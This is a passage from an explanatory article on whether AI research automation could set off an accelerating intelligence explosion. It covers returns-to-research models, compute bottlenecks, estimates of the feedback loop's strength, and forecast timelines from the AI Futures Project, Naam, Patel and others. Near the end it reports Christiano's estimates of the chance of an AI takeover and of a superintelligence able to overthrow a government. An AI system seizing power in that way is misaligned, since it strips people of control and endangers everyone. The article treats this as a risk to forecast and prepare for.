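If both growth rates are steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold yearly growth for each, which gives an r of 1. But with other estimates they collect, r is 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and effort threefold, and 3.3 if efficiency grows tenfold and effort twofold. The published figures are therefore consistent with both progress that gradually slows and progress that keeps accelerating.

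Better measurements of past progress would narrow that range, but r could still change. Researchers usually try the easiest ideas first, and some improvements have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

### Experiments need hardware

The main objection to the model is that research requires experiments as well as thinking, and automating the researchers doesn't provide more computers to run those experiments.

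If doubling research labour, with experimental compute fixed, speeds up discovery by a factor of 2^a, where a is below 1, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so a = 1/2. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less time, and progress speeds up only if r is above 2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share reflects how much researchers contribute, progress speeds up only if r is above 3.

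Even this formula may be too optimistic, since it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. The most direct test would be for a laboratory to randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

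Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of software efficiency halves that compute, the same computers can run twice as many experiments. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of labour, and the original condition, r above 1, applies again. They also argue that more efficient methods could shorten training runs, which can take months and so might limit how often AI can improve itself.

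How much this helps depends on what researchers need to test. If they can learn what they need from small models, running experiments with less compute removes much of the bottleneck. But if they have to test a method in the largest run the company's computers allow, better algorithms don't increase the number of such runs. A company also has to choose between using an efficiency gain to finish training sooner and using it to train a better model.

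Some methods, such as the transformer, also pay off more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is the capability of the model, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 10, C is 1,000. Raising A to 100 makes C ten times as large, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute. With fixed hardware, automated researchers would produce a burst of progress that ended when their ideas had outgrown their computers.

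Hardware can grow too, because better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute and data. This feedback is slower, since data centres and chip factories take years to build, but it could keep progress going after the easy software gains run out.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI's contribution to its own research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if no one added more people or compute. In their main calculation, it does so if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

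1. The returns to research effort, which they put at 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. The number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5. That is about 4.5 points per doubling.

How much each point increases research effort is unknown. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

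Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI tools gave engineers little or no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because staff probably overestimated their gain and their labour is only one part of research.

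The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one of the listed estimates suggests, while research effort grows threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough. But if the true gain was only twofold, each point was worth about 4%, which is below the threshold on either assumption.

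The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to rise, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. So they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

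A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% a point, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. In their model, each unit of extra progress then leads to another 0.6 units, which lead to another 0.36, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 units, so algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, and would then stop speeding up. Two months later, Cunningham and Whitfill helped METR produce its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That finding is compatible both with feedback that never runs away and with the early stage of feedback that does.

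A third possibility is a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model depends on two procedures, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that procedure might be spectacular, but even if it no longer needed any compute, the total would only fall by half. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts are likely, because AI will probably be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Progress could also stay narrow, with AI becoming superhuman at coding, mathematics and optimisation while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

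### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and found a much larger gap. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. AI's growing contribution may then only keep progress from slowing.

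Naam's argument relies heavily on OpenAI's figures on its own research. According to Noahpinion, the economics blog that published his essay, he takes them to show that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. If AI agents can reliably complete only 16-minute tasks, as he estimates, a person still has to divide up the work, check each piece and decide what to do next, and that person's time limits how much the agents can speed up research.

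However, the 16-minute figure is a better guide to when researchers become unnecessary than to how much agents speed up their work now. If mistakes are easy to spot, researchers can save hours by giving an agent a task it gets right only half the time.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model of the feedback suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

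METR's November report is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate. A loop with only a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength would eventually make algorithms improve about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, too little to explain the change METR measured at Anthropic. But OpenAI's own study, published later that month, fits Naam's estimate better. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Yet many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

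Anthropic may have pulled ahead, or one of the two measurements may be misleading. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's published data as richer than METR's heavily redacted report, but OpenAI was assessing itself.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the opposite direction. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

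Patel's main evidence is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous unsolved set. Patel attributes this progress to the models' persistence, their knowledge of many fields and thousands of rounds of practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks AI research can be checked in much the same way, because a new training method either produces a better model or doesn't.

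The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI still shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, even if nobody can explain why, rather than the understanding mathematicians seek. He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had found its main ingredient, a way of passing information between distant words, before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might find many such improvements.

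Patel also expects automation to provide an enormous amount of labour. He says today's AI already works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop at night or at weekends. He estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

The analogy is weakest on the cost of checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof cheaply, but testing a training method at full scale may take weeks and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI can therefore get far more practice at proofs than at large training runs. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano also expects machine learning to follow mathematics, but concedes that the field is "messier" and has more compute bottlenecks. He notes, however, that companies are putting much more money and effort into automating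 AI research than they ever put into mathematics.

Mathematics is still better evidence than AlexNet or AlphaGo was, because it covers many kinds of problem and requires long chains of reasoning. It gives good reason to expect rapid progress on the parts of AI research that researchers can test on small models. The disagreement over the compute bottleneck is about how much of the field those parts make up.

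### How the forecasts moved

Forecasters use several different milestones, and many disagreements shrink once the definitions are clear. The AI Futures Project uses three:

* An **Automated Coder** is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
* A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
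* A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

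The biggest change followed METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

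All these November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group wants companies to slow down, so the forecasts describe what it hopes to prevent.

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then tried several ways of predicting when an SAR would arrive.

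| Method | Predicted SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's scenarios with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
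| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most use evidence from Anthropic, and several extend recent trends that may include a one-time gain. The earliest date is also the least trustworthy, because it comes from a model that gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance. That model is probably flawed, and the few scenarios that match the observation are its most extreme ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required the scenarios to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

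Other people who took METR's findings seriously changed their forecasts less. Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks many of those who changed their forecasts a lot should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress.

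Christiano, who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, also became much more worried. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano estimates a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if AI development doesn't slow down. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

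His estimate for an actual takeover in 2027 is lower, at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The estimates are consistent because an AI that could overthrow a government might not try, and companies or governments might slow development before such an AI existed.

Christiano's one-in-three estimate also fits awkwardly with his 2018 prediction. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and then doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own test. Capabilities could still have risen continuously, with progress speeding up each year, but the economy would have had little time to change before the most extreme stage.

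The AI Futures Project estimates that going from an Automated Coder to a TED-AI would take 1.5 years at full speed, according to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan, an economist, models this period by assuming that compute quadruples every year and that AI does research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The halfway point depends on an arbitrary scale of capability, and Gan chose the figures as an illustration. Still, they show how people could spend most of a continuous takeoff thinking it was slow.

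### Forecasters who expect a slower climb

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a slower climb than Kokotajlo. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that even a 20% chance justifies serious preparation. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so their expectations differ greatly if there is no explosion.

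Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures model with eight adjustable numbers. Its February 2026 forecast was that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, according to METR. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts predate the Anthropic assessment.

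Panels of forecasters have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 8%. They answered more than a year before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now. Still, a doubling at one company is well short of the tripling across the field that they were asked about.

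The most alarming forecasts come from a small group of people who know one another and rely on much of the same evidence. Mother Jones reports that even within this group, most people think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away. Their forecasts are sensitive to small differences in assumptions. Changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 can turn progress that gradually slows into progress that keeps getting faster, and no one has yet measured r precisely enough to tell which case applies.
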